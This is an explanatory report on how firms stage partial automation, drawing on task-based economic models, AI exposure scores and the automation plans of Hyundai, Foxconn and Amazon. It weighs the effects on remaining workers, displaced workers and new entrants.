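# Automating the easiest work first: how partial automation is staged and what it does to the remaining workers

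## Tasks, jobs and partial automation

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. It is often partial, meaning that machines take over some of the tasks in a job, or some of the jobs in a workplace, and people do the rest. Under full automation, machines do the whole job or process. Employers who automate in steps tend to start with the work that machines handle most easily. Some economists and policymakers think this order helps workers because each wave of automation leaves people time to retrain, change jobs or retire before machines reach the harder work.

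Hyundai's car factory at Ellabell, Georgia, is a large example of partial automation. Machines do all the work in the body shop, and they paint the cars and inspect the paint, according to Asia Business Daily's *HMGMA, Future Factory with Robots and AI Applied Is Just Ahead*. Fourteen robots hang the doors, and more than 200 mobile robots carry parts to the line. People work mainly in general assembly, where the painted body gets its interior and wiring. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything* (2026) reports that 500 people work there among more than 300 robots; an executive at the plant says such a hall usually has about 30 robots. The people fit hoses, wires, carpets and trim panels, and some carry tablets and supervise the machines. Soft parts do not always react the same way when handled, and "that sense of feel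 is very hard to teach automation," said Jerald Roach, an executive in general assembly.

"Easy" here means easy for a machine. A car door can weigh a hundred pounds, and for decades two people lifted each one while others fastened it in place. Robotic arms began to do that lifting, along with welding and painting, in the 1970s and 1980s. Fitting a carpet takes far less strength, but people still do it at Ellabell. Automation therefore need not proceed from unskilled to skilled work, or from badly paid to well-paid work.

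### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A job is a bundle of tasks, which are single activities such as sorting parts or checking an invoice. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) count 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, or about 18 tasks per occupation. Machines rarely suit all of an occupation's tasks equally well.

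This makes "automate the most automatable jobs first" ambiguous. It can mean automating whole occupations one after another, such as welders this decade and assemblers the next. It can also mean automating the easiest tasks in every occupation, so that assemblers still do the wiring but no longer do the lifting. Suppose ten clerks each spend half the day typing in invoices and half settling disputes with suppliers. If software takes over the typing, no occupation has disappeared, but five clerks can now handle the same number of invoices. The firm may keep all ten because it has more disputes to settle or other work to give them, or it may keep only five. Job losses are concentrated and easy to see when whole occupations are automated in turn. When the same number of losses is spread over many occupations, both the lost jobs and the people who needed them can go almost unnoticed.

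When AI automates half of a job, the other half may not remain a separate job. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by Mert Demirer and colleagues that treats production as a chain of steps. In the model, AI takes over a run of adjacent steps and firms regroup the remaining ones into new jobs, so two half-automated positions can become one.

Li and colleagues argue that for many tasks, firms will often automate only part of the work and leave the rest to people for the long run, with no later wave to finish it. Improving an AI system from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than making it good, so further accuracy often costs more than the labour it saves. If they are right, some of the remaining work does not depend on a delay between waves for protection, because no later wave is coming. However, they also find that when one AI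 service spreads its development cost over every firm with the same task, the firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of that task. Their estimates come from computer vision, and they extend the argument to language models by analogy.

### Why the net effect on workers is not fixed

Most economists who study these questions now use some version of a task-based model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work by Joseph Zeira, David Autor and others. *Automation* (Restrepo 2023) sets it out in full. In the model, making a product requires a set of tasks, and the firm uses a worker or a machine for each one, whichever costs less. Automation happens when a machine becomes available for a task that only workers could do before. A better version of a machine already in use, such as a faster crane, does not count because it takes no task from workers.

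When machines take over a task, demand falls for the workers who used to do it, which is called the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, which lowers the firm's costs and raises output across the economy. Higher output then raises demand for workers in the tasks people still do, which is called the productivity effect. The creation of new tasks also works in labour's favour. Supervising robots from a tablet, for example, was not part of an assembler's job in 1970. Restrepo treats new tasks as a different kind of technical progress, which may or may not arrive alongside automation. Past economies could automate continually while labour's share of income stayed roughly steady, if enough new tasks for people appeared at the same time.

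The productivity effect depends on how much the machine saves. In Restrepo's formula, the productivity gain equals labour's share of value added, times the share of labour's tasks that machines take over, times the proportional saving on each of those tasks. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of value added and machines take a tenth of the tasks. Productivity rises by about 0.3 per cent if machines do those tasks 5 per cent more cheaply, and by about 2 per cent if they do them 30 per cent more cheaply. Workers lose the same tenth of their tasks either way. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the 5 per cent case a "so-so" technology, meaning it is just cheap enough to replace people but too small an improvement to create much new demand for them.

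Average pay rises in both cases, because competition in the model passes the gain to workers. Restrepo shows that pay can still fall for the group that lost its tasks, but only if the cost savings are small and the workers cannot easily move to tasks that have not been automated. If they can move by accepting small pay cuts, everyone's real wage rises. If the savings are large enough, the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect for the displaced group too.

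The model allows for crowding, the fall in pay when displaced workers compete for jobs that are not automated, so when workers can move easily, the loss is spread among more people. An interval between waves of automation could plausibly make movement easier, but it would do little to change the size of the savings, which depends on the machines. The model compares an economy before and after automation and has no timetable, so economists who study adoption speed have had to add one. It also leaves out employers' power to hold wages down and the premium that some workers earn in unusually good jobs, which they can lose when displaced.

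Employers often argue that automation saves jobs by keeping companies alive. Alex Shikany of the Association for Advancing Automation, an industry group, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that Detroit's jobs disappeared because plants failed to compete and closed, not because of robots. This is plausible for a single company, and Restrepo notes that firms that automate often grow faster than their rivals. But part of that growth comes from taking the rivals' sales. Hyundai could create all 8,100 jobs it has promised Georgia by 2031 whether total employment in car-making rose, fell or stayed the same. Restrepo concludes that comparisons between firms leave out the forces that determine what happens to displaced workers across an economy.

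### What exposure scores measure

To predict where automation will go next, researchers often rank jobs by exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The most widely used scores for AI come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, would at least halve the time each task in the O*NET lists takes without lowering quality. In the version that most later studies use, a task scores 1 if the model alone would do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks. By these scores, 80 per cent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent have at least half.

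Such a score is "not a record of workers completing tasks with AI", as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) puts it. The gap between what is possible and what people do is wide. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, set the scores beside its own usage data. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks; Claude's users were covering 33 per cent. Authorising drug refills counts as fully exposed, and Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Law, missing software and the need for a human check all slow adoption. (The 33 per cent leaves out work that people do with other companies' models, so it understates the use of AI as a whole.)

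Even if the technology were fully used, its effect on jobs would remain uncertain. Halving the time a task takes might let a firm halve its staff or serve twice as many customers with the same staff, and the exposure score is the same in both cases. The score also doesn't distinguish between jobs whose exposed half is simple and jobs whose exposed half requires expertise. That difference matters. Lund and colleagues cite a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, in which only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

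Exposure estimates also depend on which AI model does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues repeated the Eloundou method with three newer models as raters, average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. An earlier forecast of this type did badly. A prominent study classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring, but Anthropic notes that a decade later employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily.

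Exposure scores are a reasonable guide to which occupations may be in trouble, but they are poor at predicting how many people will lose their jobs. Lund and colleagues describe work by Frank and colleagues in which a weighted combination of several scores explained about 30 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, though single scores did poorly and sometimes contradicted one another. Anthropic found that official US projections of job growth to 2034 were 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of exposure in actual use, but it found no such link for the purely theoretical score.

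### Remaining workers, displaced workers and entrants

Automation can help one group of workers and harm another within the same firm, so this report distinguishes three groups. Remaining workers are people still employed after a wave of automation, either in the automated workplace or in jobs the wave has not reached. Displaced workers have lost their jobs because of automation or a plant closure. Entrants are starting their careers or looking for a first job in an occupation.

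Hyundai planned for robots before it built its Ellabell plant, so they took no one's existing job there. The company employed more than 3,800 people at the end of 2025. Any displaced workers would be at other plants that lost sales to Ellabell. Steven Ferguson of the Georgia Tech Manufacturing Institute worried about new workers, because robots often replace introductory jobs. "It does remove one rung of a ladder," he said.

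Early evidence on AI shows why job applicants and current employees need separate accounts. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that hiring of young people on permanent contracts in France has fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work, and that contract terminations have fallen too. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) found in *AI Adoption and Firm Size* that by late 2025, employment at Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11 per cent behind its earlier path, relative to other firms. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, and they found no effect on wages. Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 per cent in relative terms, while employment of experienced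 workers held steady. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19 per cent in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

The evidence on entrants is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not searching. Studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. A graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation is missing from the exposed occupation's employment figures but does not count as unemployed.

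### Three claims to test

The argument for automating the easiest work first combines three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Employers do not always automate the easiest work first, because they compare the cost of a machine with the wages it saves. They may automate a difficult task with a large wage bill before an easy one with a small wage bill. Work exposed to AI also does not always fit the usual picture of simple, low-paid work. Anthropic found that workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI earned 47 per cent more, on average, than workers whose jobs had no exposure.

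Whether the remaining workers are worse off depends on how their pay, security and working conditions compare with what they would have been without the machines. Workers can be worse off even at a firm that lays nobody off, if the work left over is harder or worse paid. The claim that the remaining workers are no worse off can also be true of a firm that stops hiring, because it does not cover new entrants.

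The last claim is that the interval between waves of automation helps people adjust. This is true only if the interval is long enough, people use it, and the jobs they move into stay out of the next wave's reach. Hyundai's next wave is its Atlas humanoid robots, which it will deploy gradually, beginning at the Georgia plant in 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). Georgia Quick Start, a state-funded programme, runs a training centre on the site and revises its courses as new machines arrive. Roach expects people to go on fitting the hoses and carpets, and said of their skill, "I don't see that going away." But Hyundai and its subsidiary Boston Dynamics designed Atlas to imitate flexible human movement.

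## How an employer chooses which tasks to automate first

For each task, an employer who wants to cut costs can compare the cost per unit of work for a person and for a machine. The person's cost is the hourly wage divided by the number of units finished in an hour. The machine's cost is the total spent on buying, running and maintaining it, divided by the number of units it produces. Automating the task saves money if the machine's cost is lower. A clerk who earns $30 an hour and types in 20 invoices an hour costs $1.50 an invoice, so software that handles an invoice for 30 cents is cheaper.

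If every task in a job costs the same in wages, the employer first automates the tasks that are easiest for machines, because those cost the least to have a machine do. As machines improve, the employer moves on to harder tasks.

### A job with four tasks

Suppose the clerk spends one hour on each of four tasks, and the $30 wage is the employer's only labour cost. The table compares wages of $30 and $25 with the cost of having software do the same hour's work.

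| Task | Software's cost | Saving at $30 | Saving at $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in invoices | $6 | $24 (80%) | $19 (76%) |
| Matching invoices to orders | $15 | $15 (50%) | $10 (40%) |
| Chasing missing paperwork | $27 | $3 (10%) | –$2 |
| Settling disputes with suppliers | $45 | –$15 | –$20 |

At a wage of $30 an hour, the firm automates the first three tasks and leaves the disputes to the clerk. The four hours of work used to cost $120. Automating the typing and the matching cuts that to $81. Automating the paperwork as well cuts it only to $78, but removes half of the clerk's remaining work. Automating the paperwork is so-so automation because it displaces as much labour as automating the typing but saves only an eighth as much money.

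If the clerk costs $25 an hour, the firm gives the third task back to the clerk, because the software for it costs $27. It still automates the typing and the matching. Pay therefore affects whether tasks near the margin are automated but hardly matters for the easiest ones. The typing would stay with the clerk only if the hourly cost fell below $6. The firm should compare software with the full cost of an hour's labour, which is higher than the wage. Li and colleagues multiply American wages by 1.45 to estimate it. If the clerk's $30 were the wage alone, an hour would cost the firm about $43.50, and software for settling disputes would almost be worth buying.

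The same arithmetic determines the time between waves of automation. This interval depends on how far apart the tasks' costs are and how fast those costs fall, and the firm doesn't choose it for the clerk's benefit. If software gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, settling disputes by software costs less than $30 in the fourth year. If it gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, the cost falls below $30 in the second year.

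AI may become able to do many tasks at about the same time. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, describes an MIT study called *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, in which people with experience of the jobs graded AI's work on more than 3,000 text-based tasks. Average success rates ranged from 47 to 73 per cent across types of occupation, and AI was improving on most tasks together instead of jumping from failure to success on a few. The study measured quality, and costs may follow a different pattern. But if costs are also similar across tasks, those that a manager expects to automate in separate stages could become worth automating within a short time of each other.

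When wages differ across jobs, firms may not automate the simplest work first. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, model how firms assign tasks of rising complexity to machines or to workers of different skill. Firms automate the middle of the range when the least skilled workers have low wages relative to what they produce and equipment for simple tasks is expensive. For example, a firm might keep a cleaner who earns $14 an hour because a machine would cost $18, but replace a $30 clerk with a $27 program. In the model, minimum wages make this pattern less likely, so raising the lowest wages can lead firms to automate the simplest tasks sooner.

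### Work that pays more than the alternatives

Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules or employers paying extra so that staff work hard and stay. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, add rents to the task-based model and show that firms then favour high-rent tasks for automation, even when machines are no better at them than at other tasks.

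Suppose the clerks earn $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, so that $10 of their wage is rent. Another firm pays clerks $20 for identical work. Software that chases paperwork for $27 an hour replaces the clerks at the first firm but not at the second, though the task is equally easy at both. The first firm saves $3 an hour and a clerk who moves to a $20 job loses $10, so together they are $7 worse off. Automating the matching leaves them better off overall, because the firm's $15 saving is larger than the clerk's loss. So-so automation does more harm when wages include rents than when they don't. It can lower total output, because it moves people out of jobs where they produced more. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an article from MIT's news office, quotes Acemoglu on the gap between profit and productivity: "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

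This argument depends on rents not adjusting fully when the software arrives. If the clerk and the firm could agree on $26, the firm would save $4 instead of $3, the clerk would still earn more than $20, and nobody would buy the software. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such bargaining would remove the problem. They also assume that new machines suit high-rent and low-rent tasks equally. If machines mainly suited badly paid work, firms might automate that first. Extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work also encourages firms to automate, but they see no waste there, because the worker who loses the extra pay also escapes the danger.

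"Automation and Rent Dissipation", a 2024 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, tests the theory that firms target jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. It divides American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and place of birth, and estimates the share of each group's tasks that machines took over between 1980 and 2016. It infers these shares from the fall in labour's share of income in industries that adopted robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery, and assumes that machines took only routine tasks. If the theory is right, pay should have dropped most for the better-paid members of an exposed group, who held the premium jobs. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages in the lower part of a group's pay range fell by about 16 per cent relative to less exposed groups, while wages between the 70th and 90th percentiles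 fell by 25 to 30 per cent.

High pay might instead reflect skill or compensate for bad conditions, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tried other measures of rent. One was how much pay laid-off workers lost when they found a new job, which compares the same person before and after. Another was how often people quit, since workers seldom leave a job that pays more than their alternatives. On each measure, automation had pushed exposed groups out of higher-rent jobs. The central estimate is that the lost jobs paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, within a range of 19 to 45 per cent.

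Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the loss of jobs paying more than workers could earn elsewhere offset 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation since 1980. This estimate is less certain than the evidence on wages because it assumes that machines cut the cost of every automated task by about 30 per cent, a figure based on industrial robots. If a job pays $135 to someone who could earn $100 elsewhere, automating it then saves the firm about $40 and costs the worker $35, which cancels most of the gain. If the machine cut costs by 50 per cent, the worker's loss would cancel only about half of the gain.

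Evidence on the order of automation is thinner. If firms go after the largest rents first, early waves should eliminate the jobs that are best relative to workers' alternatives, and later waves more ordinary ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo split their data into shorter periods and found signs of this, which they call suggestive but not conclusive. If they are right, the people in the first wave lose the most pay and have no earlier wave to warn them.

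The broader claim that expensive labour encourages firms to automate has more support. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite studies in which firms automated more after demographic change or labour-market reforms raised wages. They also cite an older finding that plants with higher wages later adopted more automation, though they note that this could have several explanations.

### Hard steps that go with easy ones

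The cost rule treats each task separately, but AI can do several steps in a row, and then a person may need to check only the last. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that this can lead an employer to automate a step that a person does more cheaply.

In one model, making a product requires a fixed sequence of steps. An AI attempt at a step succeeds with some probability, and a worker prompts the AI and checks the result until it is right. If each check takes four minutes and 90 per cent of attempts succeed, the step takes 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 minutes, on average. If the AI runs through several steps without a pause, the worker checks only the final output, but every step has to succeed. The expected time is then the checking time for the last step divided by all the success rates multiplied together.

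They illustrate this with three steps. The times are in minutes here for convenience.

| Step | By hand | Success rate of AI | With AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the worker does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in one run, it gets everything right about a quarter of the time, so the worker has to check the final output about four times on average. Each check takes four minutes, for a total of 15.6 minutes. AI then does the second step even though it fails at that step seven times in ten.

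The first step explains this. AI almost always gets it right, but checking it takes as long as doing it, so AI saves time there only if nobody checks. To skip the check, the employer has to let AI continue through the second step. Without the first step, chaining the other two would take 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 without chaining, so the worker would keep the second.

An easier step elsewhere in the work can stay manual. Demirer and colleagues also consider a step that takes eight minutes by hand and that AI gets right 70 per cent of the time, with a six-minute check. On its own, the step takes 8.6 minutes with AI, so the worker keeps doing it by hand. Two such steps side by side take 12.2 minutes as an AI chain and 16 by hand, so AI does both. A firm could therefore automate a step that AI gets right 30 per cent of the time before one it gets right 70 per cent of the time, only because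 of where each sits in the work.

The saving depends on cheap and reliable checking. In the model, the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one, extra AI attempts are free, and failures at different steps are unrelated. In a real project, a mistake in the first step may be hard to spot in the finished report, and any errors that slip through would have to count as a cost of the chain. Demirer and colleagues note that their mechanism still works if each added step requires some extra checking, as long as that checking costs less than doing the step separately.

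Chains also affect when waves happen. In another of their examples, a firm uses no AI until the AI's quality passes a threshold. It then uses AI for one easy step while quality improves a great deal, and only later for the hard step as well. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that adoption happens in jumps, based on how workers reallocate their time. AI can therefore improve steadily while employers' use of it jumps, which makes it hard to predict when the next wave will come.

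Demirer and colleagues looked for chains of consecutive tasks done with AI by linking O*NET tasks to records of what people use Claude for. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so they had a language model put them in order, and they repeated some of the tests on 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in sequence. Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than in 1,000 random reshufflings, but the average run was only 1.45 tasks long, so long chains are still rare. After allowing for differences between types of work, they also found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. In the documented processes, firms used AI less for suitable steps when those steps were scattered through the sequence. Across occupations, this effect was too small to detect.

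These are correlations, and conversations with Claude are evidence only that somebody used AI for a task, not that an employer automated it. The correlations support the idea that a task's neighbours affect whether it is automated, but nobody has yet observed a firm automating a hard step before an easier one because of the neighbouring tasks.

### Automating part of a task

An employer can also automate part of a task. Suppose software that settles every supplier dispute costs $45 for work that takes a clerk an hour, while a simpler version handles the routine 60 per cent for $9. The clerk settles the rest in 24 minutes, at a cost of $12, so the total is $21 instead of the $30 the clerk would cost alone. The $9 saving is three times what the firm saves by automating all the paperwork, so it would automate part of the hardest task before the whole of an easier one.

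Li and colleagues argue that near-perfect accuracy often costs more than it is worth. They conclude that a firm should pay for better AI until the next improvement costs as much as the labour it saves. They estimate the labour saved by measuring how much uncertainty a task involves. Identifying an animal from 500 possible species involves far more uncertainty than deciding whether a part is defective. If AI narrows the 500 species to a short list, it has done some of the worker's job. The share of time saved equals the uncertainty the AI removes divided by the uncertainty the worker would otherwise have had to remove.

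This approach rests on laboratory findings that people take longer to choose as uncertainty rises. Applying those findings about reaction times to whole working days is a large step. The approach also treats the worker's time and the AI's output as perfect substitutes, which leaves out the time it takes to understand what the AI has done.

Researchers estimated the cost of accuracy by training image-recognition models of different sizes on different amounts of data. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small model replaces about 80 per cent of the labour. A model twenty times larger, trained on four times the data for five times as many steps, raises that only to 91 per cent. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises it from 35 to 75 per cent. A firm may well stop early on the simple judgement, but it has to spend heavily on the complex one to replace most of the labour.

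Airport security screeners choose among a handful of categories when they look for suspicious bags. Li and colleagues estimate that computer vision could profitably take over 24 per cent of screeners' working time, nearly all of it in tasks whose visual part needs no human help. Zoologists, by contrast, spend 13 per cent of their time on visual tasks, such as classifying animals into more than 250 categories. Automation would be worthwhile for about 6 per cent of their time, and it would be only partial in all of those tasks.

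The number of users a system serves matters even more than the difficulty of the task. If each firm had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8 per cent of the pay for visual work that computers could do, with partial automation accounting for 8.4 points and full automation for 2.4. If one system served the whole economy, the share would rise to 99.6 per cent, with full automation accounting for 95.8 points. An easy task can therefore stay with people for years because no single employer has enough of it to cover the cost of building the system.

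These results only partly support the conclusion that partial automation is the lasting outcome. Krass reports that Martin Fleming, one of the researchers, told an MIT conference that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks". The estimates support his claim for firms that build their own systems but suggest the opposite for shared systems. Li and colleagues regard the economy-wide case as an upper limit. But many firms already buy language models as a shared service from a few suppliers, which moves them towards that limit, even if adapting a model to a particular workplace still costs money.

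Full automation in these figures covers only the visual part of a task, so a screener's job would still exist. The estimates also hold wages, the amount of work and the set of tasks fixed, and count only saved labour as a benefit of AI. The accuracy required of the AI is based on a late 2023 survey that asked people how often workers make mistakes.

### Costs the employer does not pay

In all these versions of the rule, the employer counts only its own costs and savings. It leaves out the $10 an hour that a clerk loses when software takes over the paperwork, and the losses of people who never worked for the firm. Displaced clerks apply for the $20 jobs, which lowers pay for everyone who does that work. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between American demographic groups since 1980.

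A decision can be good for the economy even if the employer ignores some of the losses it causes. If no worker in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model earned a rent (pay above what they could earn elsewhere), total output and average pay would always rise, and the objection would be about who gains and who loses. Rents make automation wasteful as well as unfair, because the employer saves money by giving up work that was worth more than its replacement. The model also assumes full employment, so it leaves out the months that displaced workers may spend without a job and the cost of learning a new one.

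The rule also gives an employer no reason to wait for those workers. A firm that delayed automating invoice matching for a year so that its clerks could find other work would give up $15 for every hour they spent matching invoices. The clerks would benefit, as would the people they would otherwise have competed with for the $20 jobs.

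## Staged automation plans in companies and governments

The cost rule gives the order in which a firm automates tasks, but not the dates. Some large companies have planned their stages years in advance, and some governments have set rules for their own staff or paid companies to automate faster.

### Foxconn: from dangerous workstations to whole factories

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, planned to automate its Chinese factories in three phases. Dai Jia-peng, a general manager on its automation committee, told the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes at the end of 2016 that Foxconn would begin with single workstations where the work was dangerous or where nobody wanted to do it. It would then automate whole production lines, and after that whole factories, keeping a minimal number of people for production, logistics, testing and inspection.

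Foxconn used danger and unpleasantness only to choose which work to automate first. That choice makes sense for a company that struggles to recruit, and a worker who leaves a dangerous station loses less than one who leaves a good job. Foxconn then planned to expand by area, from a station to a line to a building, regardless of how easy or hard the tasks in each were to automate. Dai said that automating entire lines would reduce the number of robots, presumably because one machine can serve several neighbouring steps. An assembler could therefore lose a task that was hard for a machine because the tasks on either side were easy, as in the chains that Demirer and colleagues model.

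Dai said the factories in Chengdu, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou had already reached the line or factory phase. Ten "lights-out" lines ran without workers and made products such as all-in-one computers and monitors. Foxconn had installed more than 40,000 robots of its own design and could build about 10,000 a year. Its founder, Terry Gou, had talked in 2011 of having a million robots within three years, but reaching that number at 10,000 a year would have taken another 96 years.

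The best-known job losses came before Dai described the phases. Morris (2016), in *iPhone Manufacturer Foxconn Aims for Full Automation of Chinese Factories*, reports that Foxconn eliminated 60,000 jobs at one factory in March 2016. The number came from a local government official in Kunshan, near Shanghai, who said that robots had allowed the factory to cut its workforce from 110,000 to 50,000. Foxconn told the BBC that robots were taking over repetitive tasks and that it would train employees for work such as quality control. It denied that this meant long-term job losses. The official's figure only compares the number of workers before and after, so it may include workers who left because orders fell or production moved elsewhere.

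Foxconn did not get close to the last phase in its main business. In late 2022 the Zhengzhou plant, which Dai had listed among the most advanced, still employed about 200,000 people. When workers fled a Covid outbreak there, Foxconn offered bonuses to recruit replacements, and Apple warned customers that new iPhones would arrive late. Dai had given the likely reason in 2016, when he said robots could not completely replace people because people can switch quickly between tasks. Phone models change every year, and a line built for one model needs rebuilding for the next. In 2025 Foxconn was preparing to use humanoid robots for jobs such as inserting cables at a Houston factory that makes AI servers.

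Assemblers in Zhengzhou therefore had at least six years between the announcement and any large loss of work to machines. The delay was that long because the work proved harder to automate than managers had hoped, so nobody could have told them in 2016 how much time they had.

### Amazon: fewer hires instead of layoffs

*Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* reproduces a New York Times investigation from October 2025, based on interviews and internal strategy documents that reporters obtained. Amazon's automation team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States whom it would otherwise need, saving about 30 cents on each item it picks, packs and delivers. Executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped to keep avoiding additions to the American workforce, now almost 1.2 million, while selling twice as many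 products by 2033. That would mean more than 600,000 fewer hires.

The figure of 600,000 avoided hires is the difference between two forecasts of Amazon's workforce, one with robots and one without. The forecast without robots assumes that Amazon would have doubled its sales even with the higher costs of unautomated warehouses. If those costs had slowed its growth, Amazon would have needed fewer people anyway, and robots would account for fewer than 600,000 avoided hires. But the figure also leaves out any jobs that rival retailers lose when Amazon takes their sales.

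Amazon has automated warehouse tasks in an order based on ease and cost. It bought the robot maker Kiva for $775 million in 2012, and the first task it automated was walking. Robots carried towers of products to workers who had previously covered miles a day between shelves. The newest warehouses automate what happens after packing. At Shreveport, Louisiana, which opened in 2024 as the template for future sites, people barely touch an item once it is packaged. Packages are easier for machines to handle than loose goods, which range from socks to kettles. Amazon has since developed robots that can "feel" products on the shelves, which would extend automation to loose goods.

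Amazon uses about a thousand robots at its Shreveport warehouse. The robots allowed the company to employ a quarter fewer people there in 2024 than it would have without automation, and it expected the gap to reach about half in 2026 as more robots arrived. It planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, starting with a new warehouse in Virginia Beach. The robotics team expected the programme to cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion between 2025 and 2027.

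Existing warehouses are a harder case because people already work in them. Amazon's five-year-old warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta, has roughly 4,000 workers. Amazon's analysts projected that after a refit it would process 10 per cent more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. The full reduction would raise the number of items processed per worker by more than half. The analysts also expected the warehouse to rely more on temporary staff. Amazon planned no layoffs and intended to shrink the workforce by not replacing people who left.

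Warehouses lose workers quickly. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon's hourly workforce turned over at about 150 per cent a year before the pandemic. If that rate held at Stone Mountain, 1,200 people would leave in under three months. Current workers would then need little protection from layoffs, and the loss would fall on local people who would have applied for those jobs. One man living nearby told the Times that he had passed the initial screening but had seen no job listings there for five months.

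Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group inside the company. It said that final staffing at Stone Mountain could change and that some warehouses would have more employees after a refit. It also said it planned to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season, but declined to say how many of those jobs would be permanent. Udit Madan, who leads its worldwide operations, said Amazon had a long history of spending the savings from automation on new jobs, such as those in rural delivery depots. None of this contradicts the forecast, because Amazon could open rural depots, hire seasonal staff and still employ no more people in 2033 than in 2025.

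Amazon argues that automation improves the jobs of the remaining workers. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the company's chief roboticist, Tye Brady: "We will never run out of things to do for our employees." At Shreveport more than 160 of the 2,000 employees are robotics technicians, who earn at least $24.45 an hour, while ordinary hourly pay starts at $19.50. Almost 5,000 people have gone through Amazon's apprenticeship in maintaining such machines since 2019. Technician jobs offer a route to better pay, but only for a few workers, since technicians make up about 8 per cent of the staff at Shreveport, the warehouse with the most advanced robots.

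Politics affected how Amazon presented the plan more than the order of the work. Its staff considered building an image as a "good corporate citizen" through parades and toy drives, and discussed replacing the words "automation" and "A.I." with "advanced technology". Amazon said it did not insist on this wording and that its community work was unrelated to robots.

The layoffs that followed were almost all in corporate offices, although the robotics plan alone suggested that warehouse work would shrink first. Amazon announced about 30,000 cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the first round to the company's culture and said that AI had not driven it, at least not yet.

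### Hyundai: humanoid robots from 2028

Hyundai Motor Group has the plan with the clearest dates. It intends to start using its Atlas humanoid robots for parts sequencing at the Georgia plant in 2028 and to extend them to component assembly by 2030. Sequencing means laying out parts in the order the cars on the line will need them. Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics also plans to move Atlas gradually into jobs with repetitive movements and heavy components, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*.

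Axios reports that Hyundai is starting with tasks that have proven safety and quality benefits. Safety may be part of the reason, but ease explains the order better. Atlas can lift 110 pounds, more than a car door weighs, so in principle it could start with the jobs that hurt people's backs. It is starting instead with sorting parts, which is less strenuous but easier to automate, because it needs less precision than assembly and someone can correct a misplaced part before it reaches a car.

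If Hyundai keeps to these dates, a parts sorter who retrains as an assembler in 2028 could see Atlas start on assembly about two years later, in 2030. Assemblers may have longer than that in practice, because Foxconn's experience suggests that such plans run late at assembly, and Hyundai aims only to introduce the robots into assembly by 2030, not to have them do all of it. Either way, workers who retrain for the next job along the line, which looks like the most natural choice, move into the work due to be automated next.

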